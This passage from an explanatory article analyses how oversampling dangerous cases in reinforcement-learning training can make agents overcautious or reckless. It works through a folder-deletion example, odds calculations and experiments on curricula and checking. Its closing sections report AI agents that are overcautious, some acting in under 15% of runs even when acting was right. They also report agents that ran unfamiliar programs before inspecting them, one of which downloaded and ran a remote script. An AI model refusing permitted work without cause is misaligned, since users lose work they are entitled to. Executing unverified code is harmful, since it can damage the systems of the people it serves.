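With too little training in a state, a model tends to keep its initial inclination there, so it stays reckless if it started out inclined to act and overcautious if it started out inclined to refuse. Phasing dangerous episodes out over time can also leave too little training. Suppose their share after n updates is 1/n. Their total weight still grows without limit, which is enough for the convergence theorem of Laroche and Tachet des Combes. After 10,000 updates, though, it is only about 10, compared with 100 for a constant share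 of 1%. From their planning experiments, Laroche and Tachet des Combes concluded that the theorem's condition was too weak to give convergence in a reasonable time on very hard tasks. They recommend that each state's total weight grow at least in proportion to the number of updates.

In many training algorithms, what the agent learns from one state also depends on the other states in the batch, the group of episodes used for one update. For example, advantage normalisation divides every advantage in the batch by their standard deviation, usually after subtracting their mean. At even odds, the advantages in the folder task are plus or minus 0.5 for redundant folders and plus or minus 10 for only copies. Their standard deviation is 1.1 when only copies make up 1% of the batch and 7.1 when they make up 50%. The agent therefore learns less from each redundant folder as the share of only copies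 rises.

Gradient clipping has a similar effect. It shrinks the whole update whenever its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5 and the same starting point, the update at the 1% share has a length of 0.36 and is unchanged. At the 50% share its length is 3.5, so clipping divides it by seven. The push towards deleting redundant folders drops from 0.25 to 0.018, partly because those folders make up a smaller share of the data and partly because of the clipping.

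With exact values and a table, neither step changes the policy that training is heading for. Each multiplies the whole update by one positive number, which is the same as changing the learning rate, and the theorem of Laroche and Tachet des Combes holds even if the learning rate changes at every update. The steps only slow training, provided the total weights still grow without limit.

There are two likely exceptions, inferred from how the procedures work rather than from experiments. The first occurs when the developer adds a reference penalty and normalises the advantages but not the penalty. At the start of training in the folder task, raising the share of only copies from 1% to 50% would then make the penalty about six times as strong relative to the reward. The agent would stay closer to its reference policy in every state for as long as the advantages remained that spread out.

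The second exception is clipping in small batches. In the database example, suppose the network fails in 10% of moves, there are no correction weights, and the agent chooses each method half the time. If each batch contains a single move and clipping limits the effect of any one outcome to 2, a crash counts as −2 instead of −19, and the quick method appears to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The update favours the quick method over the slow one, although the quick method is really worth −1 at that failure rate. A large batch would average the crashes with the successes before clipping and push the agent toward the slow method.

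## How an inflated base rate enters decisions under ambiguity

Most real observations are more informative than no flag but less informative than the folder task's perfect flag. A folder called "backup_old" is probably redundant, while one called "thesis_final" could easily be the only copy. Such names change the probability of danger but don't show for certain whether it is present, so the best action depends on both the name and the base rate.

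Bayes' rule separates the two influences. It works with odds, meaning the chance that danger is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a 1% chance is odds of 1/99, or about 0.01. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is when danger is present than when it is absent. The rule is then

odds of danger given the observation = likelihood ratio × base-rate odds

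Suppose 20% of folders that are the only copy have a name like "thesis_final", compared with 2% of redundant folders, so the likelihood ratio of such a name is 10. At the deployment base rate of 1%, the odds that a folder with such a name is the only copy are 10/99, or a 9% chance. At the training rate of 50%, the odds are 10, or a 91% chance.

The agent never has to do this calculation. It learns from the average result of deleting folders with such names, and that average already reflects the inflated base rate, because 91% of those folders in the enriched training mix are only copies.

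Deleting a folder that has probability p of being an only copy has an expected reward of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−20) = 1 − 21p. This is positive when p is below 1/21, or equivalently when the odds of its being an only copy are below 1/20. The table applies this test to five observations.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger in deployment | Chance of danger in training | Best action in deployment | Best action in training |
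|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | delete | delete |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9% | delete | leave |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | delete | leave |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | leave | leave |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | leave | leave |

Raising the share of dangerous situations from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds of danger by 99 for every observation, but it changes the best action only when it moves those odds across 1/20. This happens for likelihood ratios between 0.05 and 4.95. An observation that settles the question has a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity, and multiplying by 99 doesn't change either, so the best action stays the same. The best action may also stay the same for an ambiguous observation. At a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the folder still has a 9% chance of being redundant in deployment, but leaving it alone is right at both base rates.

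### The range of observations that flip

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let G be the reward gained by acting when there is no danger, and L the loss from acting when there is, both compared with holding back. The agent should act when the odds of danger are below G/L. If the base-rate odds are o_use in deployment and o_train in training, the best action flips when

(G/L) / o_train < likelihood ratio < (G/L) / o_use

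The rewards determine where this band lies, but its upper edge is always o_train/o_use times its lower edge, or 99 times in the example. If the penalty for deleting an only copy were 2 instead of 20, the band would run from 0.5 to 49.5, so even folders that look suspicious would be affected. If the penalty were 2,000, the band would run from 0.0005 to 0.0495. An agent with no evidence would then leave the folder alone at either base rate, and enrichment would matter only for folders that look very safe.

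The next table keeps the original rewards and the 1% deployment rate, and varies the share of only copies in training.

| Only copies in training | Likelihood ratios at which the best action flips | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.95 to 50 | deletes when it should leave |
| 1% | none | none |
| 4% | 1.2 to 4.95 | leaves when it should delete |
| 5% | 0.95 to 4.95 | leaves when it should delete |
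| 20% | 0.2 to 4.95 | leaves when it should delete |
| 50% | 0.05 to 4.95 | leaves when it should delete |
| 90% | 0.006 to 4.95 | leaves when it should delete |

When an agent has no evidence about a folder, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent changes its action once the training share passes 4.8%. Enrichment beyond that affects only folders with increasingly reassuring clues. The first row shows the opposite error, where the agent becomes reckless because danger is rarer in training than in use.

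The same decisions would flip if the developer kept the share at 1% and raised the penalty for deleting an only copy from 20 to 1,980. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem about this exchange between proportions and costs for two-class problems.

### Better evidence leaves fewer cases to flip

How much the band matters depends on how many cases fall inside it. Suppose the agent's evidence is a single suspicion score. Scores for redundant folders follow a bell curve centred on −μ, and scores for only copies follow one centred on +μ, both with standard deviation σ. For this arrangement, *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) gives the cut-off that minimises errors when both kinds of error count equally:

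t = (σ² / 2μ) × log((1 − π)/π)

Here π is the share of dangerous cases, and the agent should treat any score above t as dangerous. Unequal rewards add a constant to t but don't change how far it moves with the base rate. Raising π from 1% to 50% lowers t by (σ²/2μ) × log 99. That is 2.3 standard deviations when the centres of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, but only 0.8 when they are six apart.

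The table shows results for both agents with the folder rewards at the deployment rate of 1%. Each agent uses the best cut-off for its own training mix.

| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Redundant folders for which the best action flips | Average reward after training at 1% | Average reward after training at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 100% | 0.790 | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.870 | 0.305 |
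| 4 | 10% | 0.971 | 0.885 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.989 | 0.984 |

With a distance of two, the agent trained at 50% gets less reward than an agent that has no evidence and deletes everything. The agent trained at 50% deletes 0.6% of only copies, while the agent trained at 1% deletes 42%. At a penalty of 20 per lost folder, that protection doesn't make up for the work the cautious agent fails to do. If the true harm of losing an only copy were above about 156, the agent trained at 50% would be the better one, and enrichment would be compensating for a penalty the developer had set too low.

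A base rate that is wrong by a smaller factor has a milder effect. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) gives an example with 10,000 cases, 8,000 of one kind and 2,000 of another, and a classifier whose cut-off is set for equal shares. The classifier gets 15.9% of the cases wrong. Adjusting the cut-off to the actual shares reduces this to 11.2%, but raises the number of errors on the rarer kind from 319 to 756. If the rarer kind were dangerous, a developer would want the cut-off to reflect how harmful each kind of error is as well as the base rate.

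This adjustment is easy for a system that outputs probabilities. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities depend on the class proportions in its training data, or on the class weights if training used them, and that Bayes' rule can adjust the probabilities for new proportions. In the folder task, the developer would divide the odds by 99. The adjustment is harder for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which may output only actions. If the agent leaves a folder alone, you can't tell from that action whether the name had a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which would make deletion right in deployment, or 10, which would make it wrong.

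Adjusting the cut-off to follow the average suspicion score in deployment can cause more errors. When danger becomes rarer, the average score falls, so a developer might lower the cut-off to match. But the best cut-off rises, because a given score is now weaker evidence of danger. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* proves that if training used equal shares of dangerous and safe situations and only the proportions have changed since, moving the cut-off to the new average causes more errors than leaving it alone.

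### The band moves when training holds the agent near a reference

The flips so far depend on the agent always taking the action with the highest average reward. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy makes the change gradual and shifts it to different observations. In the earlier example, the reference deletes 90% of folders and the penalty has strength β = 5.

| Likelihood ratio | Folders deleted after training at 1% | Folders deleted after training at 50% |
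|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 88% |
| 1 | 91% | 57% |
| 10 | 88% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 14% |
| Infinite (flag up) | 14% | 14% |

The biggest change is at a ratio of 10, where an agent without the penalty would leave the folder alone at either base rate. The reference favours deletion so strongly that the agent deletes fewer than half the folders only once their chance of being an only copy exceeds 57%. The inflated base rate moves the agent across that halfway point for observations with ratios between 1.3 and 132. The top of this band is still 99 times the bottom, but the band has moved towards more suspicious folders. Observations that settle whether a folder is an only copy remain unaffected. A developer working with such a penalty should therefore look for changes in behaviour outside the band that the rewards alone imply.

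### The general result for histories

The folder has two possible conditions, but the same reasoning works for an environment with any number of hidden settings, and for an agent that acts on everything it has seen so far. Jiang and colleagues show this with an equation for the value of a policy π after a history τ:

V(π|τ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ|θ) V(π|τ,θ)

Each θ is one possible setting of the environment, such as an arrangement of ice on a road. P(θ) is how often that setting occurs, P(τ|θ) is the probability of the history τ in that setting, and V(π|τ,θ) is the reward that the policy π would go on to earn there. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The missing factor is one over the total probability of the history, which is the same for every policy being compared, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

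Changing the training mix changes only P(θ). For the folder called "thesis_final", the sum for deleting is 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.20 × (−20) = −0.020 in deployment and 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 × (−20) = −1.99 in training. Dividing each sum by the total probability of seeing such a name gives −0.93 in deployment and −18.1 in training, which match 1 − 21p at p ≈ 9% and p ≈ 91%.

If the history is possible in only one setting, θ*, every other term in the sum is zero, which leaves P(θ*) P(τ|θ*) V(π|τ,θ*). The first two factors are the same for every policy, so only the last affects how policies rank. The training mix therefore doesn't matter, as long as P(θ*) is above zero in both training and deployment. A shifted mix can change the best policy at a history only if that history is possible in more than one setting.

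Jiang and colleagues make this argument in their running text, and their numbered theorem is about a method for correcting the shift. They state that the probability of the history, P(τ|θ*), equals 1 when the history identifies the setting. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), corrects this by requiring only that the probability be above zero. If a clue never appears on a dry road, seeing it proves that the road is icy, even if the clue appears on only one icy trip in a thousand.

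Jiang and colleagues apply the result to agents that receive a goal in each episode, such as a place to reach. Training can oversample difficult goals without causing this problem, because the agent sees its goal. They also note that an agent can remain uncertain because finding out takes too much effort, so an agent that can easily look for a backup before deleting may avoid the problem.

In practice, an agent's history may show whether danger is present but leave other relevant facts uncertain. Choosing the extra episodes by how they ended then distorts the learned values, just as it does with replayed records. Suppose deleting a flagged folder gives a reward of −20 if someone still needs the data, which is true of 2% of flagged folders in deployment, and +1 otherwise. The average reward for deleting one is then 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, but if a developer takes the extra flagged folders from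 reports of past data losses, the agent will learn to leave flagged folders alone.

### An experiment with a hidden choice

Jiang and colleagues tested their argument with a game in which an agent walks through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. One fruit is correct in each episode, and the agent cannot observe which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%.

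Reaching the fruit is difficult. The agent has to kick open locked doors, which can take several attempts, and it loses health if it kicks a wall. A curriculum that starts with fewer rooms should therefore help. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training episodes, with ten runs of 200 million steps each:

- Random sampling used the true proportions throughout.
- The uncorrected curriculum, a refined version of Prioritized Level Replay, chose both the rooms and the correct fruit.
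- The corrected curriculum chose the rooms in the same way, but drew the correct fruit at random with the apple at 70%.

Random sampling levelled off at an average reward of about 1.0, and the uncorrected curriculum did worst. At the end of training, agents from both failed to choose the banana consistently. The agent trained with the corrected curriculum learned to choose the banana whenever it completed an episode, and it could handle more rooms. The two curricula differ only in whether they control the hidden fruit, so the informative comparison is between them. Random sampling had the right proportions, so its result mainly shows how hard the rooms are.

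The apple's share of the uncorrected agent's training swung widely because the curriculum kept selecting whichever fruit the agent was getting wrong. The best choice therefore kept switching, which made it hard for the agent to settle on either. The harm came largely from these swings, which the equation leaves out because it describes a fixed training mix.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the game with the apple correct 50% and 30% of the time. The uncorrected curriculum did less harm the further the true share was from 77%. This fits the odds calculation, in which a curriculum must multiply the odds of the apple by 1.4 to change the best choice when the true share is 70%, by 3.3 when it is 50%, and by 7.8 when it is 30%. The experiment confirms that a shifted base rate can damage a policy, but it does not test caution, because neither fruit is dangerous.

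### An experiment on invisible ice

In the second experiment, a simulated car earns reward for covering a racetrack quickly, but any tile of the track may have black ice that the car can't see. The car can't accelerate or brake on ice. The chance of ice per tile varies from track to track and averages about 6%, with little or no ice on most tracks. After five million training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the cars on longer and more complex tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

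They compared random sampling and the uncorrected curriculum with two corrected methods. The simpler correction lets the curriculum choose the track but draws the ice at the true rates. The other, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose the ice too but corrects what the car learns from it. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice on the tiles the car has not yet reached, using a rate that fits both the true distribution and the ice the car has met so far. The car learns from what happens in this second simulator. SAMPLR needs the true ice rates and a simulator that can be reset to any state.

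The table gives average scores over ten runs with their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from run to run.

| Ice in the test | Random sampling | Uncorrected curriculum | Ice redrawn at true rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
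| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the true distribution, the uncorrected curriculum scored about 75 points below the corrected methods, more than three times the standard error of the difference. It scored 38 points below random sampling, only slightly more than one standard error, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the uncorrected curriculum was worse than no curriculum.

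The uncorrected curriculum also gave the car less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because the curriculum selects tracks where the car falls furthest short of the score it could reach. Ice-free tracks are easier to drive and offer higher scores, so the shortfall there can be larger. The experiment therefore shows harm from a shifted base rate, but it doesn't show that oversampling danger made the car over-cautious. The uncorrected car's low scores on the icier tracks are consistent with too little practice on ice, although most of those gaps are also within the noise. The car that drives slowly in fair weather is an example Jiang and colleagues use to introduce the problem, not one of their results.

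SAMPLR comes closer to testing oversampled danger. It gave the car more ice per tile than the other methods, yet the car still matched the best score under the true distribution and did significantly better than the other methods when ice covered 40% or more of the tiles. So a car can practise on extra ice without becoming too cautious if training corrects for the extra ice. The experiment didn't include a car trained on the same extra ice without the correction, so it didn't measure how much excess caution the correction prevented.

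### When enrichment changes the clue itself

A developer can distort the likelihood ratio in the odds calculation as well as the base rate. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies curricula that do this. In its version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, pushing the box into its goal gives a reward of 10 when the box is yellow and −10 when it is blue. A hidden variable sets both the colour and the reward, and it makes the box blue three-quarters of the time.

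In the real game, a yellow box has a likelihood ratio of 0 for a penalty. Some curricula create practice episodes by painting the box yellow, which changes the colour but not the hidden variable. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the odds of a penalty are 3 to 1, so pushing a yellow box earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5 on average. The best policy in these episodes is never to push, even though the agent can see the colour perfectly.

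Li and colleagues tested four curriculum methods, including Prioritized Level Replay, with five runs each. Agents trained with the original versions failed to learn the task. When the researchers stopped the curricula from changing the colour, all four methods produced agents that learned the task and did better than agents trained directly on the real game. The results followed the same pattern in a maze where the colour of the goal showed whether it was safe to enter.

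A developer could easily make the same mistake with folders. To give the agent more practice with the "no backup exists" flag, the developer might switch it on for randomly chosen folders. If 99% of those folders are redundant, deleting a flagged one is worth 0.79 on average, and the agent learns to delete flagged folders. In deployment, each of those deletions destroys an only copy. To add more flagged folders to training safely, the developer has to create folders that really are only copies and flag those.

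Li and colleagues also give a test for which changes are safe, using a diagram of which variables influence which others. A change is safe for an action if, once the observation and the action are known, the change carries no further information about the rewards that the action can affect. The best action is then the same in training and in the real task for every observation that occurs in both. Changing how often backups exist passes the test if the agent's observation includes whether a backup exists, and fails if it doesn't.

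A change that fails the test may still be harmless. The test would reject enrichment in the folder task with a flag, even though the best action stays the same, because the diagram doesn't record that the flag matches the hidden fact exactly. It would also reject enrichment for clues whose likelihood ratios fall outside the flip band. The test is most useful for clearing a planned change before training. If it rejects a change, the odds calculation can show whether that change would alter the agent's actions.

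In one constructed example, an inflated base rate leads an agent to the wrong action even though it saw the relevant fact one step earlier. The fact is true in 10% of real episodes and 90% of practice episodes. The agent sees it when choosing its first action, but its second action depends on a different observation that leaves the fact out. The best first action is the same in practice and in the real task, but the best second action reverses. The best policy from practice earns 0.55 in the real task, where the best possible policy earns 0.95.

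## Memory and checking: when the agent can find out

Whether an observation is ambiguous depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that has looked for a backup and remembers the result knows whether the folder is an only copy. The training mix can still affect whether the agent looks, but not what it should do afterwards. An agent that can't look, or can't remember what it found, depends on the base rate of only copies throughout the episode.

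### Look-alike states without memory

An agent without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much reward such an agent can lose when just two states look alike. Its example has two states, one observation and two actions. Each state has a different correct action, which earns R and moves the agent to the other state. The other action loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

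An agent that can see the state earns R at every step. An agent that can't see the state and always takes the same action earns R at most once, then loses R at every later step. Choosing between the actions by coin toss at each step does better, averaging zero. An agent that remembers its last action can work out its current state, because each action always leads to the same state. By alternating the two actions, it loses R on the first step at worst and earns R on every step after that.

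The usual theory fails here because the value of an observation X becomes an average over the states that produce it:

V(X) = Σ_s P(s|X) V(s)

P(s|X) is the long-run fraction of the agent's observations of X that occur in state s. These weights depend on the environment, including the training mix, and on the agent's policy, because the agent's actions affect which states it reaches. When states are fully visible, Q-learning reaches the same action values whichever policy collects the data, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues proved that when states look alike, Q-learning settles on values weighted by how much time the data-collecting policy spent in each state.

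So the base rate can shift even if the developer leaves the mix alone. Suppose 10% of the folders in a server's archive are the only copy of their contents, compared with 0.5% in its downloads area, and folders in both places look the same to the agent. If the agent spends half its time in the archive, 5.25% of the folders it meets are the only copy, and deleting a folder is worth −0.10 on average. If it spends a tenth of its time there, the share is 1.45% and deleting a folder is worth 0.70 on average.

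The theorem that one policy is best from every starting state also fails when states look alike to the agent. Singh and colleagues describe a four-state task in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. No policy is best for both, so the training mix affects which compromise the agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1994), Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan give a method that improves such a policy in small steps. The steps must be small because each change in the policy changes the averaging weights. The method can stop at a policy that is only locally best.

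### What a check is worth

Suppose the folder agent can also check for a backup before acting. Checking reduces its reward by 0.1 and is always accurate. The agent then deletes the folder if a backup exists and otherwise leaves it. If p is the chance that the folder is an only copy, checking first has an expected reward of (1 − p) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p, compared with 1 − 21p for deleting without checking and 0 for leaving the folder.

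| Chance that the folder is the only copy | Delete | Leave | Check, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.979 | 0 | 0.899 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 50% | −9.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 95% | −18.95 | 0 | −0.05 |

Checking beats deleting when p is above 0.5% and beats leaving when p is below 90%. Raising the share of only copies from 1% to 50% therefore no longer changes the best policy. The agents trained at 1% and 50% both check, and both earn 0.89 per folder in deployment. Without the option to check, the agent trained at 50% earned nothing.

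If the true rate is 0.1%, the same enrichment teaches the agent to make needless checks, each of which loses at most the penalty for checking. The agent trained at 50% earns 0.899 per folder when it could have earned 0.979. That loss of 0.08 is much smaller than the 0.979 it would lose by leaving every folder alone.

If a check reduces reward by c, deleting a redundant folder gains G and deleting an only copy loses L, checking is best when p, the share of folders that are only copies, lies between c/L and 1 − c/G. When c is 0.3, an agent trained at 50% only copies checks, although deleting without checking would be better at a true rate of 1%. When c is 0.6, checking isn't worthwhile at 50%, and the agent goes back to leaving every folder alone. Training on 95% only copies has the same effect at the original value of c, and at a true rate of 1% the agent gives up 0.89 in reward per folder.

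Informative names narrow the result. After seeing the name, the agent applies the same limits of 0.5% and 90% to its updated estimate. The inflated base rate raises that estimate, as in the earlier odds calculation.

| Likelihood ratio of the name | Best action in deployment (1%) | Best action in training (50%) | Reward lost per folder in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | delete | check | 0.10 |
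| 0.1 | delete | check | 0.08 |
| 1 | check | check | 0 |
| 10 | check | leave | 0.81 |
| 100 | check | leave | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | leave | leave | 0 |

The serious errors now occur with suspicious-looking folders. The "thesis_final" folder, which has a ratio of 10, is worth checking in deployment, but the training mix raises its chance of being an only copy just above the 90% limit, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The margin is only 0.009, so an agent might well keep checking such folders after ordinary training. At a ratio of 100, the margin is ten times larger.

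An agent has to learn to use the result of a check before it can learn that checking is worthwhile. Early in training at the 50% mix, an agent that checks and then deletes half the time, whatever the result, earns −4.85, which is worse than leaving the folder alone. It may therefore give up checking before it has learned to act on the results. Starting some episodes just after a check, with the result in view, would teach the agent to use the result directly.

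### Agents with memory carry the training mix with them

A recurrent neural network keeps an internal state that it updates at each step, so it can gather evidence over an episode. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested what such networks learn when each episode has a new task from the same family. They compared each network with the Bayes-optimal agent, which does as well as possible on average given how often each task occurs and what the agent has seen so far.

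The researchers used 14 families of tasks with episodes of 20 steps. In ten of them, the network predicts the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin whose bias changes from episode to episode. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. For the prediction tasks, the researchers added up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained network's predictions and the optimal agent's over the episode. For the bandits, where several policies can be equally good, they compared rewards. Over ten training runs per family, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents.

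The match extends to the networks' internal states. The researchers trained a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's and found that the optimal agent could closely reproduce the trained network's outputs. The reverse worked less well, probably because the trained networks store more detail than they need.

An optimal agent starts each episode with a prior, its estimate before any evidence, that equals the training distribution. In one of the coin families, every bias is equally common, and the agent's first prediction is a 50% chance of heads. In another, coins that favour tails are more common, and its first prediction is 17%. After five heads in a row, the predictions are 86% and 55%, and after twenty they are 95% and 81%.

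If the training mix contains too much danger, an agent of this kind starts each episode too suspicious and becomes less suspicious as it gathers evidence. Mikulik and colleagues drew their test tasks from the training distribution, so they didn't measure this effect, but it follows from the match between their trained agents and the optimal agent.

Suppose an agent cleans up one server per episode. On a well-run server 0.1% of folders are only copies, and on a neglected server 20% are. Neglected servers make up 5% of servers in deployment and 50% in training. The agent judges each folder on its own and checks whenever the chance of an only copy is above 0.5%. If every check finds a backup, an agent with the deployment prior stops checking after 5 folders, and one with the training prior stops after 18. The enrichment therefore adds 13 checks, which lowers reward by 1.3, and has no further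 effect on that server. If the server turns out to be neglected, both agents keep checking.

The agent needs enough memory to find out which situation it is in. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that saw only the last few steps, performance fell sharply. Lengthening the window to the whole episode almost restored performance in some tasks, but in others the gains levelled off earlier. Once a backup check has dropped out of the agent's window, the agent can no longer use it to tell look-alike states apart. Mikulik and colleagues also caution that the agent matches the optimal one only if the network can represent the best policy and training reaches it, and either condition can fail in harder tasks.

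### New situations can hide a visible danger

The flag in the folder task removes ambiguity only if the agent can understand it. In training, the agent sees a limited set of warnings and can learn what each one means. A new warning may be just as clear to a person but still leave the agent unsure.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this makes even a fully visible problem behave like a partly hidden one. Many possible worlds agree with everything the agent saw in training but differ in situations it hasn't met. The agent can't tell which of them is real, so in a new situation its best policy is the one that does best on average across them. They call this averaged problem the epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent sees only part of the state.)

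Their opening example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right one. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it comes to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, in which case looking through the windows would be better.

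Looking through the windows is a check, and training removed the reason to make it. The same would happen to the folder agent if the "no backup exists" flag were always legible in training. A check that subtracts 0.1 from its reward would never be worth making, so the agent would learn not to check. Making danger always visible therefore protects the agent against a distorted base rate in training but does not teach it to check when a warning is unfamiliar. Including some episodes with a missing or garbled flag would make checking worthwhile again.

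Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent guesses what a picture shows, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has made 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, an agent using a standard algorithm kept repeating the same answer to a new picture, even after learning that it was wrong. Agents that switched to random guesses after a first mistake, or worked through the labels from most to least likely, did better on new pictures but performed no differently in training.

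They also prove that a policy can be the best one in nearly every possible world and still do worse than choosing at random, because of a single rare world with a large loss. The folder rewards are an example. If 5% of folders are the only copy of their contents, deleting is right 95% of the time but has an average reward of −0.05, while a coin toss between deleting and leaving averages −0.025.

Their larger test used Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels and then played levels from the game's full range. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. On new levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze,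 the PPO agent's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

These games don't involve oversampled danger, so they support the general argument about unfamiliar situations but not any claim about caution. Suppose the folder agent reads unfamiliar flags correctly 95% of the time and has no way to check. If a folder looks unflagged, the chance that it is an only copy is 0.05% at the deployment base rate and 5% at the training rate. Deleting it is worth 0.989 on average at the deployment rate and −0.05 at the training rate. So the best policy for new folders again depends on the base rate, even though the best policy for the training folders didn't.

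Ordinary training wouldn't necessarily produce that extra caution, because the agent reads every flag correctly in training and so doesn't learn what to do when its reading is doubtful. How it treats an unfamiliar warning depends on how its network extrapolates, which we can't predict from the frequency argument. Enrichment may still help if it adds new kinds of dangerous situation, since fewer warnings would then be unfamiliar to the agent.

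### Do language-model agents check?

A language-model agent can usually see its earlier steps and look things up, so it can often find out whether an action is safe before taking it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so before irreversible actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations fit the name. The researchers varied how much of this the search revealed. They ran 16 such tasks on 36 earlier models and three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted.

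| Matching records and what the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two, first shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two, first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% |

When the search reported a count of two, the agent could find the second record with one more search. Most of the earlier models opened that record in fewer than half their runs, while the newest models opened it every time. Models rarely cancelled after opening it, but they cancelled in about three-quarters of the runs where they left it unopened.

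With the note attached, the newest models were so cautious that they acted in under 15% of runs even when only one record existed and cancelling would have been right. The search results couldn't show them that there was only one record, so they faced the same choice as a folder agent without a flag or a check. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if everything an agent is allowed to read looks the same in a safe world and a dangerous one, the agent is equally likely to act in both until it asks the user. Its choice therefore still depends on the base rate after a useless lookup, however diligently it searches.

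In another task, which more closely resembles the folder example, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Among the 27 earlier models that reliably acted when such a claim was true, the average model went ahead in 28% of runs when the claim was false and in 67% when the user made no claim about the contents. The false claim apparently gave the models something to verify.

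These tests compare finished models whose training mix is unknown, so they can't show whether enrichment taught the newest ones to check. Raising reasoning effort alone, from low to high, increased the share of runs in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record from under 10% to over 90%. It acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two records and in nearly all runs with one.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent when a check is worth making, at least in the examples in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026). In one task, the agent pays to inspect options before choosing. The untrained model inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, paid 27, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. In another task, training led to more inspection. The trained model inspected every item, while the untrained one committed too early. These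 are selected pairs of episodes, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

A check helps only if the agent waits for the result and uses it. *APEX-Harm* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 executed an unfamiliar program and began inspecting its code in the same step, so its warning came after the program had downloaded and run a remote script. In another run, GPT-6 Astra got an error when it tried to read a program and executed the program anyway. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents consistently find relevant information they didn't expect and then ignore it. In that case the agent's history is no longer ambiguous, but its action stays the same.

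Developers can also build the check into the software around the model. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that holds back every action that would change something while the model checks it. The model predicts what the action will achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and tests each one using existing observations or new read-only lookups. If a test confirms a problem, the model has to propose a different action.

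On 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer applications, this procedure raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.5-27B from 58.4% to 84.7%. A rival method that looks for evidence in favour of each action reached 63.5% on the same tasks. The model could have made the same lookups without the procedure, so a large part of its problem was that it did not habitually make them.

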